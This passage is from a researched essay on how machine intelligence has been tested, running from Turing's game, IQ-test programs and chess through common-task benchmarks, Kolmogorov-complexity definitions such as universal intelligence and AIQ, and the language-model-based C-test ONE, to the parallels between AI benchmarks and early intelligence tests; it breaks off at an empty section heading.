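The effect of the character is a bigger problem for the test as a measure of intelligence. GPT-4.5 was the same model with or without it, but instructions to be terse and know less doubled its share of wins. If the construct is intelligence, most of that difference is what Messick called construct-irrelevant variance. Jones and Bergen think it doesn't matter that the success depended on a prompt, since developers could train a model to behave that way by default. They add that superficial tricks alone can't make a program seem more human than a real person. This is a fair defence of the claim that the model can pass for human. But interrogators asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games and made small talk in 61%, and not knowing something was among the most reliable signs that a player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that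 the game tests humanlikeness and doesn't directly test intelligence. In 1950, when no machine could hold a conversation, it was reasonable to expect that a machine would become humanlike and intelligent at the same time.

### Machines take intelligence tests

Other researchers used tests that psychologists already had. In the early 1960s Thomas Evans wrote ANALOGY, a program to solve picture puzzles from tests for college students. In each puzzle, the solver had to choose which of five figures relates to figure C as figure B relates to figure A. Evans chose these puzzles partly because people regarded them as a measure of intelligence (*A Heuristic Program to Solve Geometric-Analogy Problems*, 1964).

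In one of them, figure A shows a dot above a triangle with a small rectangle inside it. In figure B the dot is gone and the rectangle stands to the left of the triangle. ANALOGY solved the puzzle in four steps:

1. It split each figure into parts and listed the relations between them, such as "the rectangle is inside the triangle".
2. It matched parts of the same shape, allowing for changes of size, rotations and reflections, and wrote a rule that turns A into B: remove the dot, and move the inner shape to the left of the outer one.
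3. It tried the rule on figure C, a Z inside a larger shape with a dot above. Two of the five answers had the wrong number of parts. For each of the other three, it loosened the rule until it also covered the step from C to that answer.
4. It chose the answer that needed the least loosening, with the Z to the left of the larger shape. Everyone Evans had consulted chose the same one.

Evans estimated that ANALOGY could solve 15 to 20 of the 30 questions on such a test, where the median ninth grader got 17 and the median twelfth grader got 20. But Evans described each figure by hand as a list of lines and arcs with their coordinates, so the program never processed an actual picture. He thought a simple line-tracing program could produce these descriptions instead, and he was probably right. The more serious limitation was that ANALOGY could not answer any other kind of question.

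The computer scientist and psychologist Allen Newell later complained at a symposium of experimental psychologists that their excellent small experiments were not adding up to an account of the mind. In *You Can't Play 20 Questions with Nature and Win*, Newell (1973) suggested, among other remedies, a single program that would perform many experimental tasks, or take a whole intelligence test such as the Stanford-Binet or Wechsler's scale for adults. A collection of separate programs like ANALOGY would not qualify. For the experimental tasks, the program also had to take in the instructions for each task.

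Few people followed this up until Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, proposed "psychometric AI". They wanted the field to build systems that do well on all established and validated tests of mental ability, including tests of creativity and mechanical skill. They thought Turing's game was far too ambitious as an engineering goal, whereas psychologists could supply plenty of smaller ones. Their robot PERI took seconds to solve a coloured-block puzzle that could take a clever person half an hour. They expected a machine that passed validated tests to have many other high-level abilities as a side effect.

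Critics had objected that engineers would have to prepare a machine specially for each kind of question. Bringsjord (2011) replied in *Psychometric artificial intelligence* that this applies only to narrow tests. On Wechsler's scale, for example, an examiner might ask in ordinary conversation why car tyres are made of rubber and not plastic. The reply holds for a machine that can take the whole test, but PERI could not yet do that. Psychologists had also validated these tests on people, so nobody knew whether a machine with a high score would have the other abilities that such a score indicates in a person.

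A program from the same year gave a reason for doubt. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) describes a program of about 960 lines that averaged 96 on twelve IQ tests, where the average person scores about 100. The program recognised the type of question from keywords such as "next" and "sequence". It then checked a number series against a few standard patterns, such as a constant difference or ratio. For a word puzzle like "wi..nt", it searched a word list for letters that complete both words, such as "re" for *wire* and *rent*.

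The program's average score looks less impressive given which tests it took and how they were run. The psychologist Hans Eysenck wrote eight of the twelve tests, and the program averaged about 106 on those. On three of the others it scored 59, 60 and 84. Sanghi and Dowe had to retype most of the questions in a form the program could handle, and they had written no code for six of the nine common question types. When the program could not process a multiple-choice question, such as a picture puzzle, they gave it the credit that guessing would earn on average, which is a fifth of a point if there are five options.

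The program had no code for questions about directions, such as how far Joe is from where he started if he walks three blocks east and then four blocks south. Most people who score 106 on Eysenck's tests could probably work out that the answer is five blocks, or at least understand the question. In people, a few kinds of puzzle can stand for many abilities because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others (the positive manifold), but nothing guarantees the same pattern in a program written for the test. The missing condition is measurement invariance, which means that a test relates to its construct in the same way in two populations. Without it, a machine's IQ of 96 is only a count of correct answers, converted with a table that psychologists made for humans.

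The result shows that a machine's IQ score needs separate evidence about what else the machine can do. It does not discredit IQ tests for people or prove that they can never tell us anything about a machine. A less predictable test would have supplied some of that evidence. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to help create a unique battery of tests for a computer, but doubted that anyone would soon accept. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe had already taken up the challenge with their 2003 program. That reply is only half convincing, because Sanghi and Dowe had written that their program would fail a test with unfamiliar kinds of questions.

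Later programs had much the same weakness. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2017), in *Computer Models Solving Intelligence Test Problems*, reviewed about thirty and found that very few could handle more than one kind of test. Many had parts of the solution built in. They recommended generating new problems of many different kinds, with difficulty levels based on theory, an idea one of the reviewers had already tried in the C-test of 1998. They also found that few AI researchers had adopted intelligence tests to evaluate their systems.

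### Chess as a test of general intelligence

In 1973 Newell also suggested studying one complex task completely, and gave chess as his example. In 1958 he, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw had written that a successful chess machine would seem to reach the core of human intellectual effort. The idea was plausible because, as Newell pointed out, chess players reason, plan, evaluate positions, recognise patterns and learn in several ways, from books as well as from their own games.

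Simon had predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it was 1997 before IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Deep Blue examined up to about 200 million positions a second and scored them with a formula that its engineers had developed with the help of grandmasters. It could not read a chess book or play draughts.

People need planning, memory and learning to play chess well, but a machine that plays well does not necessarily have these abilities in a general form. Hernández-Orallo suggests that the real winners of the match were the researchers, with the help of a powerful computer. He also describes the "AI effect", in which people stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine has solved it without general intelligence. This change was justified for chess, although it can look unfair after the machine has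 won, because Deep Blue had shown that a machine could play well without general intelligence.

Chess failed as a test of intelligence, but it was an excellent way to track progress because engineers could see from wins and losses whether this year's program was better than last year's. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky had defined the field as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo observes that, under this definition, researchers only need to check how well a machine does the task.

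### The common task method

In 1969, John Pierce, a senior researcher at Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition research in a letter to an acoustics journal. The field then had no test comparable to a chess match. *Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises his argument. Pierce thought that people hear only a little of what others say and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a fluent foreigner cannot. He concluded that general speech recognition would require roughly the intelligence and knowledge of a native speaker. He also wrote that researchers were spending a great deal of money and had learned nothing basic or certain. The letter helped stop speech recognition research at Bell Labs for several years.

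ARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, did fund speech research in the early 1970s, and according to *Allen Newell*, a biographical chapter, Newell was one of its main advisers. But the teams built systems for different tasks, such as searching documents or planning travel budgets, so it was hard to compare their results. When the agency, by then called DARPA, returned to the subject in the mid-1980s, it set up a competition on a common task:

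- *Shared data.* Every team trained its system on the same recordings, with the correct transcripts.
- *A hidden test set.* The organisers kept back other recordings, so no team could adjust its system to them in advance.
- *One automatic score.* A program from the US government's standards bureau compared each system's transcript with the correct one.

The score was the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

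Here S is the number of words the system replaced with wrong ones, D the number it left out, I the number it added, and N the number of words spoken. For example, if the speaker says "do not send the second ship" and the system leaves out "the", its error rate is one in six, or 17%. If it leaves out "not", the rate is also 17%, although the command now means the opposite.

Despite this crudeness, the arrangement addressed much of Pierce's complaint. A team could no longer impress its funders with a demonstration on sentences it had picked itself. Hernández-Orallo notes that researchers who choose their own test problems may end up reporting something close to a best case, and a hidden common test largely prevents this. The funders could check every year whether they were getting better systems for their money. Because the teams shared data and a score, they could also see which techniques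 worked and copy them.

Pierce was right that listeners guess much of what they hear. The systems that came to lead the competitions also guessed, using counts of how often words follow one another in large collections of text, so nobody had to explain how a native speaker understands a sentence. In 2016 researchers at Microsoft reported an error rate of about 6% on recorded telephone conversations, roughly that of professional transcribers.

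Hernández-Orallo gives the general form of such a score. If M is a set of problems, R(π, μ) is the result of system π on problem μ, and p(μ) is the weight of that problem, the average performance is

Φ(π, M, p) = Σ<sub>μ∈M</sub> p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)]

where E stands for the expected value, since results can vary from one run to the next. No term in the formula refers to an ability or a construct. To use it, researchers only have to agree on the problems, the scoring rule and the weights.

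### From speech to ImageNet and GLUE

The habit of measuring results spread through AI. Hernández-Orallo reports that more than 60% of the papers at a conference on AI and law in 1987 had no evaluation, compared with 20% in 2011. The best-known common task of that period was the ImageNet competition, which ran from 2010 to 2017. Teams received about 1.2 million photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. Their programs then had to label new photographs, for which the organisers kept the correct labels secret. A program could give five labels for each photograph, and it made an error if none was correct.

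The winning error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton cut it to 15% with a neural network, a program that learns from examples by adjusting millions of numbers. The runner-up, which used older methods, had 26%. Decades of theoretical argument had not settled whether neural networks were worth pursuing, but this result convinced most researchers who worked on images within a few years. By 2015 the best error rate was under 4%.

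A researcher who had practised on the categories had an error rate of about 5%, and some people concluded that machines now saw better than humans. But about 120 of the 1,000 categories were breeds of dog. Telling a Norfolk terrier from a Norwich terrier is hard for most people, and it has little to do with seeing that a cup is about to fall off a table. The competition's results were sound, but they measured only the labelling of photographs.

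Keeping the answers secret did not fully protect the test set, because teams could learn a little about it from each score they received. The organisers therefore limited teams to two submissions a week. In 2015 they found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used several accounts to submit about 200 times, and barred the team from the competition for a year.

GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), which researchers at New York University and other institutions released in 2018, applied the method to written English. It combined nine tasks, most of them from existing datasets. In one, a system had to decide whether a sentence was grammatical, in another whether a film review was favourable, and in several whether one sentence followed from another. An online leaderboard ranked systems by their average score across the tasks.

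In Hernández-Orallo's formula, this average gives every task a weight of one ninth. No theory of language supports equal weights or explains why understanding should consist of these nine tasks. The designers wanted varied, difficult tasks that already had good data, much as Binet did when he put together his scale. They also gave the average a much broader name than "word error rate". Deborah Raji and colleagues later criticised treating a collection of tasks as a measure of a general ability.

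GLUE worked well for comparing methods, but scores on it rose quickly. The best systems at its release averaged about 70 points. Google's language model BERT reached 80 in the same year, and its success helped convince researchers to first train one large model on general text and then adapt it to each task. By mid-2019 the leading systems had passed 87, the estimated human score, and GLUE's designers had already prepared a harder set of tasks called SuperGLUE.

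## From 1998: mathematical definitions of intelligence and tests built on them

GLUE weighted its tasks equally without a theory to justify doing so, but a few researchers had been working since the late 1990s on a theory that could supply weights. They based it on the mathematics of computer programs, which can be used to describe how complex a problem is without counting how many people fail to solve it.

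The central idea is Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long record of coin tosses almost always has high complexity, because it has no pattern to exploit and the program has to contain nearly the whole record.

Nobody can compute this number in general. To prove that a program is the shortest, you would have to rule out every shorter program, and some of those run forever. No method can always distinguish a program that will never stop from one that is merely slow. A search can find shorter and shorter programs, but it gives only an upper limit on the number.

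The number also depends on the programming language, or "reference machine", but only to a limited extent. If a 200-bit program in language B can run everything written in language A, then any file is at most 200 bits more complex in B than in A. For a file of a million bits, the difference hardly matters.

### Letter series with a calculated difficulty

In 1998 José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used this idea to build the C-test, a set of letter series like those in IQ tests. A computer generated each series with a small program, and the shortest program that a search could find determined its difficulty. They used a variant of Kolmogorov complexity by the mathematician Leonid Levin, which adds a charge for running time:

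Kt(x) = min<sub>p</sub> [ length of p + log<sub>2</sub>(steps p takes) ]

Running for a thousand steps adds about 10 bits to a program's total, and running for a million adds about 20. Counting running time makes the measure computable, because once a search has found a program with a total of 15 bits, it can ignore any program that runs for more than 2<sup>15</sup> steps.

| Complexity | Series | Next letter |
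|---|---|---|
| 9 | a, d, g, j | m |
| 14 | c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d | d |

The easy series moves forward three letters at a time. One way to solve the hard series is to set aside the first two letters and split the rest into blocks of four. This gives b, d, b, c and then c, e, c, d. Each letter in the second block is one later in the alphabet than the matching letter in the first, so the next block starts with d.

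Any series can continue in many ways, so the designers admitted a series only if every program of about the shortest length that produced it gave the same next letter. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives a, b, b, c, c as a series that fails this check. The next letter is c if the rule is one a, two b's and three c's, but d if the rule is one a and then every later letter twice.

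Unlike Terman, the C-test's designers fixed the difficulty of their items before anyone took the test. Hernández-Orallo reports that in early trials people did worse on the more complex series and their results correlated with their IQ scores. But a well-founded measure of difficulty doesn't stop a programmer from writing a program that only solves letter series. When Sanghi and Dowe's small program passed IQ tests in 2003, interest in the C-test as a test of general intelligence for machines fell sharply.

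### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) raised another objection to the C-test, that the subject only watches a series and never acts. They collected about 70 definitions of intelligence and condensed them into one: "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

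The formal definition is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> · V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

- *π* is the agent.
- *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate, provided that their total reward never exceeds 1. It includes the coin game, chess and infinitely many others.
- *V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>* is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, a number from 0 to 1.
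- *2<sup>−K(μ)</sup>* is the weight of the environment, where K(μ) is its Kolmogorov complexity. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a 10-bit environment counts for 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one for about a millionth.

This is the weighted average from the previous section, extended to include every computable task and given a rule for the weights. Legg and Hutter could not weight infinitely many environments equally, so they appealed to Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. IQ tests rely on it too. After 2, 4, 6, 8 the expected answer is 10, although the formula 2k<sup>4</sup> − 20k<sup>3</sup> + 70k<sup>2</sup> − 98k + 48 also gives those four numbers and continues with 58.

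The step from there to the weights is open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. A preference for simple explanations does not imply that success in simple environments should count for more. Simple environments are also not always easier than complex ones. If an extremely complex environment gives the full reward whatever the agent does, even an agent that does nothing gets a perfect result.

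The definition has some attractive consequences. Deep Blue would score very low, because chess has a small weight and the machine could do nothing else. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward, and usually repeats the best one, would score higher. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, would score highest. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

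Nobody can calculate Υ for a real agent, because the weights depend on Kolmogorov complexity and the sum has infinitely many terms. Legg and Hutter accepted this because they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared their definition to that of a random sequence as one with no pattern. No finite set of checks can establish that a sequence is random, but if passing the checks were the definition, someone could construct a patterned sequence that passed. Boring's definition of intelligence as what the tests test has the same weakness.

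### The ranking depends on the language

Complexity depends on the programming language used to measure it, which hardly matters for a long file but matters a great deal here. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Agent A gets the full reward in the first and nothing elsewhere, and agent B gets the full reward in the other two. Another programming language might reverse the complexities.

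| | Weights of the three environments | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First language (2, 3 and 5 bits) | 0.25, 0.125, 0.031 | 0.25 | 0.156 |
| Second language (5, 3 and 2 bits) | 0.031, 0.125, 0.25 | 0.031 | 0.375 |

B is now far ahead, although the agents have not changed. No complexity changed by more than three bits, but three bits in the exponent change a weight by a factor of eight. A translator between two real languages can easily take hundreds of bits, so the weights could change by far more.

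Legg and Hutter knew that rankings could change in this way, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent machines, as long as the reference machine was simple. Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved how large it can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They imagined an environment that gives zero reward for ever if an agent's first action is the one AIXI would choose, and full reward for ever otherwise. One can design a reference machine that gives this environment a weight of 0.999. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. A similar construction can bring the score of any agent that a computer can run, even one that does nothing, as close to the maximum as one likes.

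Leike and Hutter call the measure "entirely subjective". They hoped someone would find a natural reference machine, but attempts to find one had failed. For example, one could require a machine with a short translator to some standard language, but then someone has to choose the standard. The machines in their proofs are contrived, and the result does not show that two ordinary programming languages would produce different rankings of real agents. But the formula can't be used to rank agents until someone chooses a language, and the theory gives no reason for choosing one over another.

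### AIQ, a test made of random programs

In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) had already tried an ordinary reference machine. They used BF, a tiny programming language with eight symbols, and added a ninth that produces random values. Their Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ) is an agent's average reward over a large sample of random BF programs.

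Each program acts as an environment that reads the agent's recent actions and writes an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. Each extra bit of length halves a program's chance of being sampled. Because the sampling already weights programs by length, the score is a plain average. Legg and Veness ran every program twice, once with the sign of the rewards reversed, so that an agent acting at random would score zero.

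They tested six agents, most of them on 10,000 samples. With 100,000 rounds per environment, the order from lowest to highest was:

1. *Random*, which picks any action.
2. *Freq*, which usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores what it observes.
3. *Q(0)*, a standard learning method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation.
4. *Q(λ)*, which also passes credit back to earlier actions.
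5. *HLQ(λ)*, which adjusts its own learning rate.
6. *MC-AIXI*, a workable approximation of AIXI that builds a model of its environment and simulates possible futures.

Legg and Veness had expected this order. In shorter trials, MC-AIXI fell in the ranking because it learns slowly, while the order of the other agents stayed the same. MC-AIXI scored higher when it could simulate more futures.

Legg and Veness gave up several parts of the definition to get a usable test. They discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond, and they replaced the definition's unlimited future with trials of fixed length. They didn't know the complexity of each environment, so they used the length of one program that produces it. The earlier C-test involved searching for the shortest program, but for a program of 15 symbols this meant running more than two trillion candidates. Legg and Veness also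 tuned most of the agents' settings on the test, so the scores are closer to a best case.

The result gives little evidence about how much the choice of language matters. The order held when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols or swapped the reward and the observation on the tape, but these were small changes to a single language. They describe the result as one data point.

They also had no human scores. In a related test from the same year, with small random environments, people did no better than a simple form of Q-learning, an algorithm that chooses actions from a table of numbers. Legg and Veness suspected that random patterns suit algorithms better than people. Hernández-Orallo, who helped to build that test, points to its many simplifications, such as the lack of noise and other agents. Either way, a test on which people do no better than this algorithm misses most of what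 people mean by intelligence. The AI researcher François Chollet later objected more generally to definitions that have no human reference.

### A language model as the reference machine

In October 2026 Hernández-Orallo returned to the C-test and replaced the simple computer with a language model. The simple computer had no information about the world, so a program to list the kings and queens of England would have to contain all their names, while a language model needs only the words "the kings and queens of England".

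In the new test, C-test ONE, a program is a description in ordinary English. Its length is the number of bits needed to encode it when likely words cost less than unlikely ones:

c(p | x) = −Σ<sub>i</sub> log<sub>2</sub> P(p<sub>i</sub> | x, p<sub>1</sub> … p<sub>i−1</sub>)

Here P is the probability that the model assigns to each piece of the description after reading the visible part of the series (x) and the earlier pieces. The difficulty of an item is the smallest code length of any description that lets the reference model continue the series, plus the logarithm of the number of pieces of text the model reads and writes in the process.

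Items go through four stages:

1. A model from Google, Gemini 3.6 Flash, invents a rule, such as the first letter of each chemical element's symbol.
2. The same model runs the rule several times, to check that it always gives the same series.
3. It also writes rival rules that fit the visible terms but continue differently. The program shows more terms until every rival costs clearly more than the intended rule.
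4. A small model has to continue the series with the help of a hint. If it succeeds, the item is certified.

The examiner can be weaker than the systems it tests because it starts from the rule, which the examinee has to discover. When the reference was Qwen3-14B, a small open model, 51 of the 151 candidate items passed every stage.

One item cycles through Michelin stars, basic tastes and days of the week: 1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday, and so on. The visible part stops after four tastes. Qwen3-14B failed with the hint "basic tastes" but succeeded with "5 basic tastes", because the number implies a fifth taste, umami. The hint took 31.6 bits and the reasoning 10.2, for a difficulty of 41.8 bits. The twelve models that took the test gave 14 correct answers in 36 attempts, and their most common mistake was to go back to "sweet". A person who has seen only four tastes could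 reasonably do the same. This answer counts as wrong because the rival rules that produce it take more bits under Qwen3-14B, which is a weaker guarantee than the word "unquestionable" suggests.

Across the 51 items, calculated difficulty had a rank correlation of −0.79 with the models' success, so it predicted fairly well which items they would fail. The number of characters in the original rule, a much cruder measure, reached −0.68. With Phi-4-reasoning, a model from a different family, as the reference, the gap was much wider, at −0.72 for calculated difficulty and −0.36 for character count. The theory therefore seems to predict failure better than character count does, though how much better depends on the reference model.

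Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which it solves half the items. For the ten models that also appear in an index the research organisation Epoch AI compiled from other benchmarks, the two measures correlated at 0.87. The score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is hard to interpret. The model refused 100 of 213 requests, perhaps because the odd series resembled attacks and triggered its safety filters. Hernández-Orallo used a version that passes refused requests to another model, which probably wrote about two fifths of the replies.

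The most ambitious claim is that a weak model can prepare items too hard for the best current models. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the twelve models, these items range from 190 to 380 bits, where its fitted success rate is below a third. But only ten items fall in this range. GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of them on most attempts, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 3% to 56%. The method clearly produces items that strong models usually fail, but the point at which items become too hard is still a rough estimate.

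To check the dependence on language, Hernández-Orallo repeated the calculation with three reference models. The resulting rankings of the twelve examinees were almost identical, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. But each reference model's measure suited that model best, so he kept the reference models out of the ranking. On 28 items that Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning both certified, each model's own difficulty figures predicted its failures better than the other's did.

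This answers Leike and Hutter in practice but does not refute them. The three models were likely to agree because they learned from similar human text, two belong to the same family, and all three worked on items written by the same composer. Hernández-Orallo accepts this human bias, including the bias towards English and Western culture, because it makes the difficulties meaningful to people. In 2007 Legg and Hutter had wanted a measure independent of any species or culture. They had also criticised the original C-test because the examinee only continues a series, and C-test ONE keeps that limitation.

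### Choosing between definitions

If no definition can be proved correct, people still need a way to choose one. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, uses four criteria that the philosopher Rudolf Carnap proposed for replacing an everyday concept with a scientific one:

- *Similarity.* The new concept should apply in most cases where people used the old one. A definition of intelligence as speed over 100 metres would fail.
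- *Exactness.* Its terms should have one clear meaning, for people and machines alike. "Memory" is a risky term, because one can add more of it to a computer but not to a person.
- *Fruitfulness.* It should help researchers to formulate general laws, which in practice requires that they can test it.
- *Simplicity.*

Carnap allowed a new concept to differ somewhat from the old one if science gained from the change. When zoologists narrowed the word "fish" to exclude whales, the new concept didn't match ordinary usage but was far more useful to them.

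Chen compares six definitions of intelligence: IQ scores, complex problem solving, reward maximisation, adaptation to an environment, learning efficiency, and prediction. He favours prediction but finds that it does not explain how a good forecast leads to useful action. His Extended Predictive Hypothesis therefore defines intelligence as the ability to predict the future accurately and to benefit from the predictions.

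By these criteria, universal intelligence does well on similarity, but it is exact only after someone has chosen a reference machine. Its fruitfulness is mostly theoretical, since researchers can test only approximations of it. Chen's proposal is closer to being testable, but it also needs weights. A program that forecasts rain and one that forecasts an opponent's chess moves may both predict well and benefit from doing so. To rank them, someone has to decide how much each kind of prediction counts.

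## What AI benchmarks share with early intelligence tests, and what they do not

While a few theorists looked for the right weights, most developers went on comparing language models by their average scores on large collections of questions. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. BIG-bench, released in 2022, has 204 tasks from 450 contributors, including guessing a film from a row of emoji and finding a checkmate in one move. GLUE and MMLU both have "understanding" in their names, and companies encouraged people to read the scores as measures of understanding. When Microsoft's model DeBERTa beat the human score on SuperGLUE in January 2021, the company wrote that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

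In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) examined ImageNet and GLUE and argued that no finite dataset can stand for vision or language in general. Their title comes from a children's book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world, but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks. To study broad abilities, they recommend other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one component at a time.

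Their argument applies equally to MMLU and BIG-bench, but a finite set of tasks can represent a much larger one if it is sampled well. A poll of 1,000 people can describe a country of millions because pollsters know who belongs to the population and can sample it at random. Nobody can list all the tasks that involve language, and BIG-bench's contributors submitted whatever interested them. Scores could still predict performance on other tasks if abilities are correlated across models, as they are across people, but showing this requires evidence of those correlations, not just a large number of tasks.

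### Values in the choice of tasks

Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li compared benchmarks with IQ tests in 2023. They call intelligence a thick concept, meaning that people use the word both to describe and to praise, as they do with "healthy" or "open-minded". People who design tests of intelligence therefore make ethical choices even when their decisions look purely technical.

Test designers have to choose which tasks to include. Researchers in computer vision made labelling objects their central task, although it is only one part of human vision. That choice becomes awkward when the labels are contentious, as in programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. Designers also have to choose a standard of validity. A test might predict school grades well and health badly, and designers cannot use statistics to decide which of the two matters more.

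Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li also describe path dependence, in which early results shape later ones. If a school gives fewer resources to children with low IQ scores, those children may do worse on the next test, and the original score will look like a good prediction. In AI, methods that do well on popular benchmarks attract money, hardware and researchers, which help them do even better. Nobody knows how well some rival methods would work with as much investment as neural networks have received.

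They recommend that designers state their values, and they praise HELM, a benchmark that Stanford researchers released in 2022. Its designers chose tasks, such as detecting toxic comments, for their social importance and listed what they had left out. This is good advice. Values affect which questions go into a test, but whether one system answered more of them correctly than another is still a matter of fact.

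Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, traces the positive connotation of "intelligence" to the word's political uses. Aristotle argued that people with more reason should rule those with less, and European colonisers later made a similar argument. The word was uncommon in English until the late nineteenth century, when it spread along with eugenics, the movement to improve human stock by controlling who had children. Terman was a eugenicist, and so was Carl Brigham, who used the Army tests to rank races and went on to create the SAT, the American college admission test. Brigham later admitted that his racial analysis was baseless. Cave takes no side on the science of mental testing and says this history does not refute it. But the history may help explain why a score for "intelligence" impresses people more than a word error rate does.

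### How close the parallel is

Binet built his scale to place pupils, before psychologists had agreed on a theory of intelligence. Benchmarks also had a practical origin. In 1962 the Auerbach Corporation began to compare computers on standard tasks so that buyers did not have to weigh every feature, and by 1976 the US government was using benchmark programs in its purchasing. DARPA's speech competitions helped a funder see what it was paying for. The parallel is weaker for GLUE and BIG-bench, which served no particular decision of this kind. A school could find out that it had used Binet's scale to place a child in the wrong class, but it is hard to say what would show that a GLUE average was wrong.

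Convenience played a large part in the choice of items for both early intelligence tests and AI benchmarks. Binet kept whichever tests worked in practice. GLUE's designers informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals, but dropped many because of licensing problems, complicated formats or scores that were already too high. According to Raji and colleagues, the final set neglected negation and the ways in which context changes what a sentence means. For MMLU, students gathered questions from free online sources such as practice exams. Unlike these benchmark designers, Binet and Terman could check their items against age. Older children can generally do more than younger ones, so an item that ten-year-olds failed as often as six-year-olds was suspect.

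An IQ score combines memory, vocabulary and reasoning in one number, and the GLUE average similarly combines scores on tasks such as judging grammar and classifying film reviews. The computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff pointed out in 2012 that the same percentage can mean very different things on different tasks. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for classifying irises, but not for deciding which mushrooms to eat. Rankings of AI methods also seem to be less stable than rankings of people. People keep much the same order when one broad set of mental tests replaces another. For AI methods, Nguyen (2026), in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, describes a "benchmark lottery", in which small changes in the choice of tasks can substantially alter which method scores best.

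AI researchers mostly do not justify a new benchmark by its agreement with old ones, as Terman and Merrill did with the Stanford-Binet in 1937. They usually recommend it because its results differ. SuperGLUE was attractive because systems that had caught up with people on GLUE fell well behind them again, whereas an IQ test that most bright children failed would have seemed faulty. ImageNet's designers included some categories to match an older benchmark called PASCAL, but only to keep the two tasks consistent. Hernández-Orallo came closer to Terman's practice when he compared his C-test ONE with an index of existing benchmarks.

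Finally, people in both fields have treated a score as if it were a real entity. Cave quotes the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who described how scientists turned intelligence into a single entity, located it in the brain and gave each person one number for it. People who concluded from the Army tests that America was a nation of children made this mistake. Microsoft came close to it when it called DeBERTa's result a "milestone", because DeBERTa had only slightly outscored a group of people on eight sets of English questions.

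### Norms and secret questions

A person with an IQ of 115 scored higher than about 84% of people of the same age. A benchmark score of 85% gives no such ranking, because it isn't calculated relative to a population. Ye, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model psychometrics*, note that psychologists need many test takers for their statistics, while developers can run a benchmark on a single model. Even the human scores that companies use for comparison can be unreliable. MMLU's designers estimated that experts would get 89.8%, using the results of top candidates for some exams and educated guesses for the rest. In 2023 Google announced that its model Gemini Ultra had outperformed human experts on MMLU, with 90.0%.

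Psychologists also worried about reliability much earlier. Spearman was already correcting for errors of measurement in 1904. Because children can't answer 16,000 questions in a test, his successors had to examine each item closely. AI developers could use more questions instead, and Ye and colleagues think this probably makes benchmarks quite reliable. But extra questions don't help if a model's answers change with the wording or if many of the questions are faulty.

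Both fields have tried to keep test material secret, with mixed success. Terman printed the whole Stanford-Binet in a book in 1916, but the US Army later printed Alpha in several equivalent forms to make coaching harder, and publishers now sell IQ tests only to qualified professionals. The organisers of the speech and ImageNet competitions hid the test answers. MMLU and GSM8K appeared online with their answers, so anyone could run them without an organiser. As a result, companies that train models on much of the public web can include the answers in their training data by accident.

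Some benchmark designers have gone back to keeping questions secret. *AusClinBench* (2026), a test on Australian clinical policy, has 30 public questions and 112 secret ones. Models averaged 68.3% on the public questions and 72.0% on the secret ones, but as the designers point out, this comparison is not a test for contamination.

### Training toward the test

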